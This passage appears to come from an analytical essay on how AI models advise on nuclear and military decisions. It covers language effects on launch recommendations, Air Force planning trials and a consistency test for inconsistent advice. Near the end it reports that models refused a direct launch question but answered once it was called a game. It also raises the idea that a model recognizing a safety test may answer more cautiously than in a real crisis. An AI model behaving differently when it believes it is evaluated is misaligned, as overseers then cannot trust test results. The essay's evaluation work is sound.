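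The language of the question can also change the advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. Launching would guarantee victory with no risk of retaliation. In one version, the country was already winning easily and had no need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended launching in 40% of 30 runs in English, but in none of 30 in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended it in 53% of runs in English and 13% in Japanese.

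Touchent then told Claude which language to write its analysis in. The table gives the share of runs in which it recommended launching.

| | Analysis in English | Analysis in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 93% | 37% |
| Question in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language of the analysis mattered more than the language of the question. In Japanese, Claude's reasoning often mentioned moral costs and millions of lives, neither of which was in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Claude learned these associations from Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, which was shaped by the bombings of 1945, but he could not check this because he had no access to the training data.

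The table also shows that Claude recommended launching in 40% of runs when the question was in English and no language was specified for the analysis. When it was told to write all its analysis in English, which it would presumably have done anyway, it recommended launching in 93%. This instruction has nothing to do with the crisis, yet it changed the advice more than switching the question to Japanese did.

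Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, recommended launching in most runs in every language. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win and didn't mention civilians, so these models may simply have been playing the game as it was set up.

### Planning an attack and deciding on one

AI has done much better at military planning. In the Air Force's best-known trial, held in Las Vegas, software from seven teams planned how to carry out missions. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account, reports that the tools produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

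Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, add that the vendor of the best tool had cleaned up the data and prepared the written material before the software received the problem. In a real headquarters, someone would have to do that work during the crisis, which could easily take longer than the 18 minutes saved. The trial also lasted only two weeks. One participating officer described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point.

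Quoting only the best of several tools also makes the result look better than it is. Suppose seven equally good tools each produce 30 plans, and each plan has an 85% chance of being workable. The highest of the seven scores would average about 93% through luck alone. This effect is too small to explain a 49-point lead over people, but the winning tool would probably score somewhat lower if tested again.

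The Air Force's previous trial was less one-sided. The software had to choose weapons and aircraft for a given set of targets, and it produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). Not all of the AI's plans would have worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes one that proposed infrared-guided weapons without properly accounting for the weather. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one adjustment would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

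Fixes like that are possible because experts can check a plan, for example by working out whether a bomber has enough fuel. But "viable" means only that the plan could work, and a workable plan for an attack that shouldn't happen does more damage than an unworkable one. The task in the earlier trial was to plan how to strike the targets, so none of the ten plans could have been to leave them alone.

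Two exercises at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025 came closer to strategy, with AI advising the people who made the decisions. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes one team that asked a system based on GPT-4o for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, yet one still defended the plan by saying "The machine said it was okay", a clear case of automation bias. The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

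In the other exercise, student Army strategists proposed an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final policy was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, which fits Lamparth's comparison with experts. The AI also didn't mention Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that such systems can't reason beyond their data, but the students hadn't mentioned Taiwan either, and nothing in the scenario suggested it. These are anecdotes about one old model, as Wilcox and Metcalf partly acknowledge.

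### Judging advice when nobody knows the right answer

None of these studies can show which recommendations were correct. No nuclear power has used nuclear weapons against another, so there are no outcomes to compare the advice with. Payne points out that the human record may also mislead, because we have only seen crises that ended without nuclear use, and some of them may have ended that way by luck. Experts would disagree about many of the benchmark's scenarios, and Jensen and colleagues did not ask any experts to answer them.

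The models may also behave differently when they recognize the crisis as a game. Touchent called the task an academic game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. All nine took part once the task was described as a game. Games may therefore make models look readier to use nuclear weapons than they would be in a real crisis. But a model that identifies a prompt as a likely safety test could also give more cautious answers than it would give a real government. Better-disguised tests would help, but a test that looks exactly like a real nuclear crisis is hard to build.

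Even so, some of the advice must be wrong. Claude recommended launching in 40% of runs with one English version of Touchent's question and 93% with the other. The crisis is the same in both, so launching is either the better recommendation in both or in neither. If launching is better, Claude was wrong in 60% of runs with the first version and 7% with the second, an average of 33.5%. If not launching is better, Claude was wrong in 40% and 93%, an average of 66.5%. Either way, it gave the worse advice at least a third of the time.

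More generally, if a model recommends an option in a share *a* of runs with one wording and a share *b* with another, and the change of wording is irrelevant, its average error rate is at least the smaller of

(*a* + *b*)/2 and 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2

This test needs no past cases and no agreement about nuclear strategy, so a minister's staff can use it in a situation without precedent. They do have to be sure that whatever they change is irrelevant to the decision. The language of the analysis is irrelevant, but the country being advised matters, and a deadline may matter too.

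Inconsistent advice may do little harm when the options are about equally good, as two diplomatic notes might be. That is harder to believe of a nuclear threat and no nuclear threat, yet the models' answers varied between these on 24% of the benchmark's escalation prompts. Unpredictable behaviour can also be good strategy, since an enemy who can guess the next move can prepare for it. In that case, the adviser should recommend acting unpredictably and explain why, and the odds of each action shouldn't depend on an instruction to write in English.

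Gemini gave the steadiest answers in the benchmark's crises but also recommended nuclear use most often, so steady answers are not a sign of restraint.

Asking once won't reveal that a model's answers vary. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. A minister who asks once has an 80% chance of getting a different recommendation, and if he asks five times, he still has a 33% chance of never seeing the threat. His staff would have to ask 14 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That takes a few minutes, and they can vary the wording each time.
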